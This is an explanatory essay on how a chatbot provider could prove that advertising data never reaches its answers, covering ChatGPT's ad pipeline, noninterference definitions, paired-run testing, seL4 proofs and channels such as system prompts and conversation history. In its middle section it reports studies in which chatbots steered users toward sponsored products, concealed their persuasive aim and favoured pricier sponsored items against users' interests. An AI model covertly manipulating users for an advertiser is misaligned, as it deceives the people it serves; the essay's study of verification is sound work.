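# Proving that advertising data does not reach a chatbot's answers: information-flow isolation and remote attestation

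## The promise that ads do not influence answers, and the system it describes

OpenAI, like some other companies that run AI chatbots, sells advertising in its chatbot, ChatGPT. It promises users that the ads have no effect on what ChatGPT writes, but nobody outside OpenAI can currently check that. Two tools from computer security, noninterference and remote attestation, might together let a provider prove that ad data (anything derived from advertisers, campaigns, bids, auctions or the performance of ads) never reached the program that wrote an answer. Noninterference is an exact definition of "no influence", under which changing one class of inputs changes nothing in a given class of outputs. In remote attestation, a processor signs a statement of which program a server has loaded, so that a distant user does not have to take the operator's word for it. ChatGPT makes the best test case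 because OpenAI has described its advertising in more detail than its competitors have.

### What an answer depends on

A chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment of text is. The software picks a fragment, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers fixed in training and are the same for every user. They also depend on the context, which is all the text that the operator's software gives the model for that reply. Besides the user's question, the context usually includes earlier turns of the conversation and operator instructions that the user never sees, and it may include notes from past chats or pages from a web search. The software normally picks each fragment partly at random, so the same question can get different answers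 even when nothing else has changed.

Ads can influence an answer only if something about them gets into the model's weights, its context, or the software that controls how the model runs, none of which the user sees.

### The commitment

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in the United States. The announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), set out five principles. Under "answer independence", Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, wrote that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", that answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you", and that ads "are always separate and clearly labeled". She was addressing a worry raised by reports in December 2025 that OpenAI's models could give sponsored content priority inside responses, as PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after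 monthslong delay* (2026) recounts.

When the test began on 9 February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated the sentences about influence and helpfulness word for word, and the company has barely changed the wording since. The post ended with a list of things that "will always remain true", including the independence of answers.

The commitment combines different kinds of claims. Anyone with a free account can see whether an ad carries a label. The claim that OpenAI optimises answers for helpfulness concerns the company's aims in training and tuning its models, which a user can at best guess from the results. The claim that ads "do not influence" answers is about cause and effect inside OpenAI's servers, and neither post defines the phrase. The part users can see has also changed slightly. According to AdExchanger's *So Begins ChatGPT's Endless Ad Iterations; YouTube Affiliates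 With AliExpress*, the ad unit has lost its heavy shading, its prominent "Sponsored" wording and finally its box, and now looks more like ordinary response text.

The commitment also covers only the answers ChatGPT gives. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The brand chooses the material the agent draws on, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*, so advertisers influence its replies by design. OpenAI can fairly say that these are not ChatGPT's answers, but anyone who wanted to prove that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers would have to mark exactly where those answers end and the sponsored agent's replies begin.

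ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts have no ads, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI doesn't show ads to people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were next after the United States, and by 11 August the company had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gives a total of over 40 countries at the end of that month, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the October figure as 89.

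### From the conversation to the ad

On 21 October 2026, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, two of OpenAI's engineering leads, published *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance* on OpenAI's *Engineering* page. The post describes the ads system (the models, code and databases that select, price and deliver ads). In one of its examples, which Search Engine Journal relays in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new product lines, without connecting the two.

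The conversation goes to a language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator, which is separate from the answering model that writes the reply. Its builders told AdExchanger that the orchestrator condenses the conversation into a text summary and calls other tools to fetch ads. If the user has left ad personalisation on, it also receives "nonsensitive information about the user's past conversations". People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland do not get personalised ads at first. The orchestrator uses all this to write one or more search queries. In the Yosemite case, a query might be "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", which combines two interests that the user had kept separate.

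The system also turns the context of the conversation into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then searches an index for close matches and retrieves a pool of candidate ads. The search is approximate, which in systems of this kind is faster than comparing the context with every ad.

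The next step is filtering. Datta told AdExchanger that ChatGPT receives "millions of requests per minute", too many for people to apply the ad policies by hand, so OpenAI has turned the written policies into machine-learning models. In his example, the filters have to distinguish someone talking about their own mental health troubles, where OpenAI allows no ads, from someone learning about mental illness in general, where an ad might be acceptable. OpenAI's January statement made no such distinction and said ads were "not eligible to appear near" health, mental health or politics. The two statements may be compatible, if OpenAI's filters apply the intended meaning of "near". Still, a plain public promise has become a threshold inside a classifier, and only OpenAI can see where that threshold is.

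The system then scores the ads that remain. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, lists signals that include the intent of the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and "context hints", in which advertisers describe where an ad might belong. Other models predict clicks and conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for the ads business, told AdExchanger that the system also takes into account whether a product would offer the person anything newly useful. For example, a traveller who has said they will drive their own car should not get an ad for a rental.

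The best candidates enter an auction, which Awan called "very similar" to a second-price auction. In a textbook second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays roughly what the runner-up offered, so nobody gains by bidding less than the ad is worth to them. In OpenAI's version, a higher bid can lose to an ad the system rates as more relevant. The winning ad appears below the answer with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short text and an image. Often no ad wins, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome".

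The published accounts disagree on some steps. Search Engine Journal says the auction selects the winner, while AdExchanger says the orchestrator makes the final decision. Digiday's *As OpenAI's ChatGPT ad delivery improves*, written in the spring, puts the check for sensitive conversations first, whereas in the October description the system filters after retrieval. The design may have changed in between, or the reporters may have simplified it. A proof about the system would need a single, exact description.

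### What OpenAI claims about the separation

Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, highlights the parts of the engineers' account most relevant to isolation. Ads and answers run on separate models and code, though both can use the conversation. The choice of ad does not feed back into the answer, and the answer does not wait for the ad. She also notes that this is OpenAI's own account, not independent evidence.

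In this design, the conversation flows to the ads system, and nothing flows from there to the answering model. The design is sensible, and there is no particular reason to think the engineers have misdescribed it, but some of the claims are stronger evidence than others. Separate code can still share a database or a cache. If the answer does not wait for the ads system, a delay or outage there leaves the reply on time, but the software could still use advertising data whenever it arrives promptly. A reply that does not depend on this turn's ad could also depend on the previous turn's, or on last month's click statistics. The most important claim is that the choice of ad does not feed back, and this restates the original promise in engineering terms. None of the claims covers what went into the answering model's training.

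### What outsiders have looked at

Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* is the most detailed outside look at the running system. Buchodi, an independent investigator, recorded the traffic between OpenAI's servers and a set of phones whose users had consented. The ads arrived as structured blocks in the same data stream as the answer, while the model was still responding. One account received six ads in six conversations, each related to the topic being discussed. For example, planning a trip to Beijing produced a Grubhub offer to deliver Chinese food. This is good evidence that ads are matched to conversations, and it suggests that some piece of OpenAI's software handles both the ad and the answer before they reach the phone. Traffic to a phone cannot show what the answering model received, so the recordings do not test whether answers are independent of ads,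 and Buchodi does not claim that they do.

Advertisers are no better able to check the promise. They get totals for impressions, clicks, spending and conversions. Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, told Adweek that advertisers should not expect reports of the prompts behind their ads. Withholding the prompts protects users' privacy, but a company that suspected a rival's ad spending was influencing ChatGPT's recommendations would have nothing to examine.

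Some third-party verification exists, but it checks where ads appear, not whether they influence answers. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (5 October 2026) announced more measurement partnerships and work on "brand suitability", the trade's term for whether an ad runs beside material that the advertiser is happy to be seen with. The pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), two firms that check ad placements for advertisers, also concern brand suitability. Users want to know whether the advertiser's money affected the text above the ad, and no outside party appears to have published an audit of that. OpenAI reported in March that its ad pilot had shown "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but those metrics measure whether people believe the promise, which they might do even if it were false.

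### Other providers

Google and Microsoft were earning billions from AI-powered ads before OpenAI started running ads, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* (2026). Google's ads run in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the parts of its search engine where a model writes the response. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to personalise the ads on its platforms. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that his AI company, xAI, would let them pay to appear in the suggestions of its chatbot, Grok. That is close to the opposite of answer independence. The Meta and xAI statements are both more than a year old, and companies often revise such plans.

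Anthropic said in February 2026 that its assistant Claude would stay free of ads. Its Super Bowl commercials that month featured a trainer and a therapist who break off their advice to plug products. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetization, conceded that the commercials were funny but said they did not reflect how ChatGPT works. A company that sells no ads has no ad data to keep out of its answers, so only companies that sell ads have to prove that they keep it out.

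### The provider as the party to be checked

OpenAI runs both the answering model and the ads system, earns money directly from the ads, and is the only party that can observe how the two systems interact. By 31 August 2026, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or on outcomes such as sales. Under that kind of pricing, an answer that makes the reader slightly more willing to buy is worth slightly more to OpenAI. A team that uses revenue figures to tune a product can move it towards such answers without intending to or noticing.

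The pressure on this promise will probably grow. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* cites an advertising revenue target of $2.5 billion, and AdExchanger mentions a goal of $100 billion by 2030, on which an OpenAI executive declined to comment because the company had filed to go public. Shomair ranks user trust first and advertisers last. Digiday responds by recalling earlier pledges, such as Facebook's privacy promises. Facebook settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over those promises in 2011, and data on up to 87 million people later reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Other companies' failures are weak evidence about how ChatGPT works today, but better evidence that a company can gradually weaken a pledge without changing its wording. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, made a similar point the day after launch. He set the promise about answers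 beside OpenAI's stated plan to add new formats and new ways for businesses to reach users, which he saw as a large loophole.

An ordinary audit would offer limited assurance because OpenAI controls the machines and could run different code after the auditors leave. A trusted execution environment (TEE) might solve this problem. A TEE is a processor feature that isolates a program and its memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the operator's administrators. The processor can also compute a cryptographic hash, in effect a fingerprint, of the code loaded there and sign it with a key that the operator is not supposed to be able to extract. A user's device could compare that fingerprint with the one for code that independent reviewers have read, and refuse to send the question if they differ. A match would identify the program, but the reviewers would still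 have to judge whether it keeps ad data away from the answer. To do so, they need a more exact definition of influence than any OpenAI gave in its announcements.

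## Noninterference: an exact meaning for "no influence"

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives an exact definition of influence for machines shared by users with high and low security clearances. Nothing the high-clearance users do may change what the low-clearance users see. The test compares two runs of the machine from the same starting state, one with a full history of commands and one with every high-clearance user's commands deleted ("purged"). If the low-clearance users see the same outputs in both runs, for every possible history, the high-clearance users do not interfere with them.

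Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated this in a form that is easy to carry over to other systems. Every action belongs to a domain, meaning a group of users or programs, and a policy lists which domains may influence which. Let test(h, x) be the output that action x returns after the machine has gone through history h. Let purge(h, v) be the same history without the actions of any domain that the policy bars from influencing v. The machine is secure if

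test(h, x) = test(purge(h, v), x)

for every history h and every action x that belongs to domain v.

For ChatGPT, one domain would contain the advertisers and the ads system, and the other would contain the users. Actions in the ads domain include uploading a campaign, raising a bid and updating click statistics. Purging removes all actions in the ads domain and keeps the users' messages. Noninterference requires every answer to be the same as if nobody had ever bought an ad.

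Earlier security models used access control rules, which specify who may read or write which file. Rushby objected that such rules give no guidance where the mechanism itself is inadequate, and that an obviously insecure system can fully satisfy them. Noninterference instead describes the result. OpenAI's statement that ads and answers run on separate models and code has the same weakness as access control rules, because it describes only a mechanism.

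### Secrets and untrusted sources

The definition began as a rule about secrecy, but people who worry about ads in a chatbot worry that advertisers' bids will corrupt the answers, and few worry that the answers will reveal the bids. Security researchers call protection against such corruption integrity, and they usually cite the model Kenneth Biba proposed in the 1970s, which reverses the secrecy rules. Under secrecy rules, a person with low clearance may not read secret files, and a program that handles secrets may not write to public ones. In the strictest version of Biba's model, a trusted program may not read less trustworthy data, and an untrusted program may not write to more trustworthy data.

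Noninterference uses the same equation for confidentiality and integrity. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, gives the example of a system that takes sets of numbers from high-level and low-level users and returns each set in some order. For confidentiality, the high-level input must not affect the order that the low-level user sees. Integrity swaps the two groups, so the low-level input must not affect the order that the high-level user sees. Ad data can therefore take either role in the formula, as a secret that answers must not reveal or as an untrusted source that must not affect them. This means that tools researchers built to protect military secrets can also protect answers from advertisers.

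### The property for an assistant

Let u be everything the user has sent, and let a be the ad state, meaning all the ad data that exists when ChatGPT answers. Let r be the random seed, a number from which the software derives all its random choices, so that the same seed reproduces the same choices. For fixed weights and a fixed seed, answer independence becomes

Answer(u, a) = Answer(u, a′)

for every user input u and every pair of ad states a and a′.

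The possible ad states have to include the empty one, in which there is no advertising at all. Suppose OpenAI shortened every answer a little to leave room for an ad below it. The answers would be the same whichever advertiser won, so comparing them across advertisers would show no difference, even though advertising had changed every answer. Rushby's purged history rules out this kind of influence, but the equation with a and a′ does so only if one of the two can be empty.

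Because u is the same on both sides of the equation, an ad's effect on what the user asks does not count as interference. Someone who sees an ad for trail shoes and then asks about trail shoes has sent a different message and wants a different answer. Questions about the ad itself are harder. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI's Asad Awan has said that the model does not know when ads are present and cannot refer to them unless a user explicitly asks about one. A useful answer to such a question has to depend on the ad, so the equation fails for that input. The promise would need a stated exception, with rules for when ad data may enter and what it may affect.

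Anything else that can differ between the two runs, such as pages from a web search, has to be included in u or held fixed. This applies to the program too. McLean concluded in *Security Models and Information Flow* that treating causes properly in such models requires counting programs as explicit inputs. If OpenAI replaced one version of its software with another because the second sold more shoes, each version could satisfy the equation even though OpenAI had used ad data to choose between them. The equation also holds the weights fixed, so a model can satisfy it even if ad data influenced the weights during training.

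### Answers that involve chance

Users never see the seed. They see one answer drawn from many that the model might have written, so the natural version for them compares probabilities:

Pr[Answer = y | u, a] = Pr[Answer = y | u, a′]

for every possible text y. This is probabilistic noninterference.

The fixed-seed version implies the probabilistic one, provided that the seed is chosen independently of ad data. Otherwise, an operator could generate an answer from each of ten seeds and send the user whichever one mentioned the advertiser. For each seed, the model's answer would be the same with and without the campaign, so the fixed-seed equation would hold, but the answers users received would still favour the advertiser heavily.

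The secrecy reading does not imply the fixed-seed version. Suppose two brands are equally good and the software picks one by tossing a coin. If ad data decided which side of the coin stood for which brand, each brand would still appear half the time. Somebody who sees only the answers could learn nothing about the ad data, so the secrecy reading is satisfied. But for any given toss, the ad data would determine which brand the user saw, and a user who cares about integrity could reasonably object. The fixed-seed version is therefore the better statement of the promise, and it is also easier to test.

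Much of the older literature on systems that involve chance uses a weaker definition, which compares only which outputs are possible and ignores how probable they are. McLean defends these "possibilistic" definitions as simpler to work with, while granting that they have limits. They are too weak for a chatbot because sampling typically leaves a tiny probability for almost any text. The set of possible answers therefore stays about the same whatever the advertisers do, and a model that recommended a sponsor 99% of the time could pass. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a small example of the same problem. A system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and the specification leaves the choice open. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system passes. But a programmer could follow the specification and still leak the secret, by building a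 version that always outputs the secret bit.

A provider that could not achieve exact equality might offer a bound on the difference. The usual measure is the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers, P and Q:

D = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over all texts y. D is also the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, such as "the answer recommends this brand". Exact noninterference means D = 0, and the weaker promise is that D never exceeds some small number ε. How small it has to be depends on the scale of the service. With ε at 0.001, ad data could alter about a million answers in every billion, and an operator that earns money from ads has a reason to use up the allowance where it pays best.

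### Why no single log can show it

Some security rules apply to each run of a program separately. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A log of one run is enough to show that the program broke this rule in that run. But if a log shows ChatGPT recommending a shoe, with the maker's ad below the answer, it can't show whether ad data influenced the recommendation. That depends on what ChatGPT would have written if the ad data had been different, which the log of that run doesn't record.

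Clarkson and Schneider call a rule that can be checked against each execution separately a trace property, where a trace is the record of one execution. They call rules about whole sets of executions hyperproperties, and noninterference is one of these. The fixed-seed equation is a 2-safety hyperproperty, which means that any violation can be shown with two finite runs. If two runs had the same user input and seed but different ad data, and produced different answers, they would show that OpenAI's system violates the equation. The probabilistic version is harder to refute, because a model that varies its answers can give two different ones even when the ad data has no influence.

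A complete log of the context would be useful evidence, because anyone could check it for ad data. But it wouldn't be enough to rule out influence, because ad data could also affect what the software puts into the context. If the software picked three web pages out of thirty partly by looking at who was bidding, the log would contain three ordinary web pages and no trace of a bid. To find the influence, an auditor would have to know which pages the software would have picked under other bids, which again means comparing two runs.

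### Testing with paired runs

Comparing runs is something people can actually do, so it is worth working out how far it gets them. Suppose, as an invented example, that ChatGPT recommends a certain shoe brand in 30% of its answers about running shoes while the brand's campaign runs, and in 27% when it does not. If we sort the answers only by whether they recommend the brand, the distance is

D = ½ (|0.30 − 0.27| + |0.70 − 0.73|) = 0.03.

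The distance between the full distributions of answers is at least this large, and it could be larger because the sorting discards the wording and the order in which brands appear.

Random variation could easily hide a gap of three points in a few hundred answers. The standard formula for the number of answers needed in each arm of the comparison is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

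The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so the test gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real effect of this size four times in five. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.27, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4071 / 0.0009, or about 3,550 answers per arm and 7,100 in all. The number of answers needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks, and detecting a gap of 0.3 percentage points instead of 3 would take around 365,000 per arm.

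A tester who can fix the seed needs far fewer answers. If ad data has no influence, two runs with the same seed but different ad states give the same answer. If the two distributions are 0.03 apart, at least 3% of such pairs must differ, whatever the mechanism. The chance that n pairs all match is then at most 0.97 to the power n, which falls below 20% at 53 pairs and below 5% at 99. About fifty pairs can therefore replace 7,100 independent answers. However, the test requires software that reproduces its output exactly. Servers that process many users' requests together often don't, because tiny rounding differences can depend on which other requests are in the batch. The tester also has to control both the seed and the ad state, and for ChatGPT only OpenAI can do that.

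Outsiders can only run a more expensive version of the test. The shoe company could switch its own campaign on and off at random times and ask ChatGPT the same questions from ordinary accounts. Random timing matters because a campaign usually starts when a new shoe comes out, and the new shoe also changes web pages and reviews. But a company that learned its ads were getting its shoes recommended would have little reason to publish the result.

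Finding no difference across the 7,100 answers would be fairly good evidence against an effect of three points or more, for this brand and these questions, in the weeks of the test. It would reveal little about smaller effects, and nothing about an effect on how warmly ChatGPT describes the shoe. Simply testing more brands would not solve this, because testing 200 brands at 5% significance would produce about ten false alarms even if advertising data had no effect. A proof would cover every brand, question and size of effect, but only for the system as modelled. A paired test runs on the real machine and can expose a channel that the proof's model left out, so I would want both.

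### No channel, no influence

A proof might seem out of reach, because nobody can explain in detail why a large language model writes what it writes. It turns out that nobody has to. Write the answer as

Answer = F(w, c, r),

where w stands for the weights, c for the context, r for the seed, and F for whatever the neural network and the sampling software compute from them. Suppose that the surrounding software chooses w, c and r, and every other setting, without any access to ad data. Two runs with the same user input and different ad data then call F with identical arguments, and a function with identical arguments returns an identical result. The argument works for any F at all, including one with a trillion weights that no one can interpret.

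If the ad were instead placed in the context with an instruction to ignore it, the proof would have to show that F returns the same text for every possible ad. That is a claim about the inside of the network, and no known method could establish it for a model of this size. Keeping ad data out of the answering process altogether makes a proof feasible, because the proof then only has to cover ordinary software.

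The simplest way to prove noninterference is to list every way the answering process can receive anything (network connections, files, shared memory) and show that none of them leads back to ad data. Where a program has to handle both kinds of data, programmers can use a type system that tracks information flow. They label each variable as ad data or answer data, and the compiler rejects any program that lets ad data affect answer data. The type system must also catch indirect flows. For example, a program might set a limit of 300 words when an ad is waiting and 400 when there is no ad. The limit depends on the ad even though the program never copies the ad anywhere, so the type system treats whatever the program sets inside such a branch as ad data. The drawback is that the compiler also rejects some harmless programs.

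Self-composition is more precise. The verifier follows the program with a copy of itself in which every variable is renamed, gives both copies the same user input but different ad data, and proves that their answers match. This turns a claim about two runs into a claim about one run of the combined program, which standard verification tools can handle. The network appears twice in the combined program, but the verifier can treat it as a black box, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Clarkson and Schneider credit Barthe and colleagues with the construction and show that it extends to any rule whose violations can be demonstrated with a fixed number of runs.

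A service that runs for months goes through histories far too long to examine one by one. Rushby's report contains a version of the "unwinding theorem", also due to Goguen and Meseguer, which replaces them with conditions on single steps. The prover first defines when two states of the machine look the same to the answering process, and then has to show that:

- states that look the same produce the same answers;
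- states that look the same before a step still look the same after it;
- a step by the ads system leaves the machine looking as it did before.

Noninterference for histories of every length follows by induction.

### What it took for a real kernel

All of this assumes that the operating system's kernel keeps programs on the same machine separate. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented in *seL4* what they believed was the first complete, machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the code of a general-purpose microkernel. A microkernel is a kernel reduced to essentials such as memory, scheduling and messages between programs. Their microkernel, also called seL4, has 8,830 lines of C.

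The proof divides the machine into partitions and assumes a policy specifying which partitions may send information to which others. The theorem is that if any two states of the machine agree on a partition's contents, on everything allowed to send to it, and on the scheduler, the partition's contents will still agree after any number of steps. In one small system in the paper, information flows from one partition to a second but not back, which is the structure needed for ChatGPT's ads.

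seL4 also has a separate theorem under the name "integrity", and the word could mislead here. It limits what a program can change. It would stop the ads system from writing into the answering process's memory, but would not stop the answering process from reading the ad database. Answer independence needs the information-flow theorem, which the team files under confidentiality.

The work took 21 months and about 51 person-months, on top of the roughly 25 person-years spent proving that the C code matches its specification. It also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so one partition could detect whether another still held a reference. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare reference that no partition can delete. As they had expected, ordinary two-way messaging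 was also a channel, because a sender that waits for the receiver gets information about it. An answering process that waited for the ads system to accept the conversation would have the same problem, so OpenAI's claim that answers do not wait for ads matters.

The assumptions have changed somewhat since. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the correctness of the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, while automatic checks have removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. In 2026, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced that the firm Proofcraft had finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. The proofs still assume that devices that read and write memory directly are absent or well behaved, and seL4's *Verified Configurations* excludes the hardware that would restrict them. This matters a lot for chatbots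 because large language models run on graphics processors and similar chips, which move data this way. The 2013 proof also assumed a machine with a single processor. The result therefore cannot simply be transferred to a server that runs ChatGPT, but it shows that such a proof is possible for real code and roughly how much effort it takes.

### Why proofs about the parts may not add up

A chatbot service consists of many programs on many machines. If the programs' behavior involves chance or unspecified choices, connecting programs that have each been proved secure can produce an insecure service. McCullough (1988) examined this problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*.

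Suppose two services, A and B, each send and receive hidden messages, and A also receives hidden ad records. Each service sends a random number of messages and, at the end, publishes whether the total number of hidden items it sent and received was odd or even. On its own, A reveals nothing about the ad records, because its random number of messages masks how many there were. B's messages mask what B received in the same way. But if A and B exchange messages only with each other, every message adds one to both totals, so the totals differ by exactly the number of ad records. Anyone who compares the two published results learns whether that number was odd or even.

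The example depends on the loop. If B sent its messages elsewhere, A would not count them, and they would go on masking B's total. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition as long as there is no feedback. McLean found a similar pattern across a family of definitions. Most survive when one system only feeds another, but many can fail when outputs return as inputs. The engineers' claim that the choice of ad does not feed back into the answer therefore matters for a second reason. If it is true, OpenAI could verify the answering service and the ads system separately, with some hope that the results would hold for the combined system. Click statistics would create a loop if they returned to the service that builds the context, even through a monthly report.

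Stronger definitions still hold when systems are connected in a feedback loop. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) gives one, called restrictiveness. McLean's separability is simpler. It requires the system to behave like two independent systems, with any behaviour of one compatible with any behaviour of the other. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* calls this unrealistic in practice. It is also the wrong requirement for ChatGPT, where a proof has to rule out the ads system influencing the answers but still allow the conversation to influence the ads.

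### Timing

The seL4 proof explicitly excludes timing. Programs that share a processor also share its caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, so one program can slow another down by using its own memory. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes a remedy that Sison's group is trying to verify. The kernel must either divide each shared component between the programs or reset it at every switch, and then wait until a fixed time before starting the next program. Ge and colleagues had earlier found that the Intel-type and Arm processors they tested lacked some of the instructions this requires. An experimental processor design from a collaboration with ETH Zürich now has them, but the proof is still in progress.

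For military secrets this is a serious gap, because the receiving program may be hostile and able to measure time. It is less serious for an answering process, because a delay can change the text of an answer only if the software acts on the time, and reviewers can look for the places where it does. Suppose a web search gives up after two seconds. A burst of work in the ads system on the same machine could then delay the search so that the answer loses one of its sources, and the recommended shoe might change even though no ad data had crossed any boundary in the code. Running the two systems on separate machines would remove the shared caches, but they might still compete for the same network or search service.

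## Paths by which ad data can reach the answering model

A proof that ad data never reaches an answer must start with a list of the routes the data could take. While ChatGPT is running, ad data could enter the text in the model's context, affect which model or settings the software uses, or disturb the arithmetic on the machines. Click data used in training is a separate problem. OpenAI could close most of these routes with ordinary engineering, but a few have to stay open because the assistant needs to read shops' websites to be much use for shopping.

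### Hidden instructions and feature flags

ChatGPT's context begins with a system prompt, which contains OpenAI's instructions for how the model should behave. Adding a sentence such as "recommend our partners where relevant" would be the most direct way to sell influence over answers. A less obvious path is through feature flags, which are switches that turn a function on for some accounts and are often used to run experiments on part of a user base. The flag that turns on ads could also select a system prompt with an instruction to give shorter answers, so an account's ad status could affect its answers without the prompt mentioning an advertiser.

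OpenAI can close this channel by having the answering service load a system prompt that reviewers have read and take its settings from a file that the ads system cannot write to. The prompt may contain rules about ads, such as how to reply when a user asks about one, as long as the text is the same whether or not ads are running.

Two recent experiments show how strongly a chatbot can steer people's choices if an operator lets ad data reach the answering model. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". When the search engine promoted these books, 22.4% of people chose one, barely above the 20% expected by chance,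 compared with 61.2% when the chatbot promoted them. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect, and when the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its aim, fewer than one person in ten noticed it.

The sponsored books were a random selection, no better on average than the others, so the promotion must have caused the difference. But this chatbot had instructions to sell, and an advertiser's name that entered the context by accident would probably have a much smaller effect. Picking an e-book is also a low-stakes choice.

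In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the operator's interest in a sponsored product conflicts with the user's interest. Most models favoured the company in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. When users were already making a purchase, GPT-5.1 interrupted with sponsored options 94% of the time. The results don't show what OpenAI puts in ChatGPT's context, but they suggest that an operator who gives a model sponsor information can't rely on its judgement to protect the user.

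### Ads in the response stream and the conversation history

In traffic Buchodi recorded in April 2026, the phone received ads in the same stream as the answer. The stream was a series of small messages over one open connection, and most of the messages carried text from the model. Each ad block also contained the advertiser's account number and four encrypted tokens, which appear to be used to track clicks and detect forged ones.

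Sending ads and answers in the same stream is not evidence that ads influence answers. A program at OpenAI combines the ads with text the model has already written, so ad data could influence that text only by reaching the model earlier. Sending them over separate connections would not be evidence of independence either, because an operator could put an ad in the model's context and still send the user's copy of the ad separately.

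The tokens allow a small test that nobody seems to have published. Buchodi points out that the first nine bytes of each token are readable without OpenAI's key and include the time a server created it. The token in one Home Depot link was created at 11:30:08 UTC on 26 April, 95 seconds before the user's browser opened the shop's page. If the tokens for an ad were always created after the model had finished its answer, that would be some evidence that the ad had not influenced that answer. However, OpenAI might choose an ad well before it creates the tokens, and the test does not cover other ad data, such as last week's click rates.

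The program that combines ads and answers creates a more realistic risk on the next turn. A language model keeps no record of the conversation between turns, so the software has to resupply the earlier messages each time. If it rebuilt the history from the combined stream, old ads would enter the context, possibly including ads the user never saw. *Ads in ChatGPT: reverse-engineering which ones get shown*, a blog post by the software vendor Cloro, reports that ChatGPT sends the same ad several times as an answer streams. Among responses that contained ads from two advertisers, the interface displayed one ad in 82.9% of cases, both in 4.4% and neither in 12.7%.

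Some text could belong to either side. According to EconoTimes, a separate model writes a neutral introduction for each ad. The block that Buchodi published has an empty "preamble" field, which may be where that introduction goes. If the software stored the introduction as the assistant's text, the answering model would receive it on the next turn as part of its own earlier reply.

OpenAI can prevent all of this by building the history only from the user's messages and the answering service's own output, which it would save before adding any ads to the stream. Reviewers could check this by reading a short piece of ordinary code.

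According to Stellar Moments' summary of an interview with OpenAI's Asad Awan, if someone asks ChatGPT what an ad is about, it will reply that it doesn't know. This is weak evidence that the model has no access to the ad, since an operator could also instruct a model to claim ignorance. Users can instead press a button to ask ChatGPT about the ad, which works like pasting a link into the conversation.

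The button is a good solution because it makes the ad part of what the user sent. The answer may then depend on the ad without breaking the noninterference equation, provided the button passes on only what the user could see, such as the ad's text and the page it links to. It should not pass on the advertiser's bid or the system's estimate of how likely the user is to buy. The ad would stay in the conversation history after the user changed the subject. OpenAI could remove it after one reply, but the user would then have to press the button again to ask a follow-up question about the ad.

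### Memory and user profiles

ChatGPT can put notes from a user's past chats into its context, and the ads system also draws on past chats when personalisation is on. In an example Awan gave in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, someone planning a hike shows interest in a pair of shoes, or ChatGPT predicts they would like them. The shoes go on sale a few days later, and an ad for them appears in a conversation about revising a work email.

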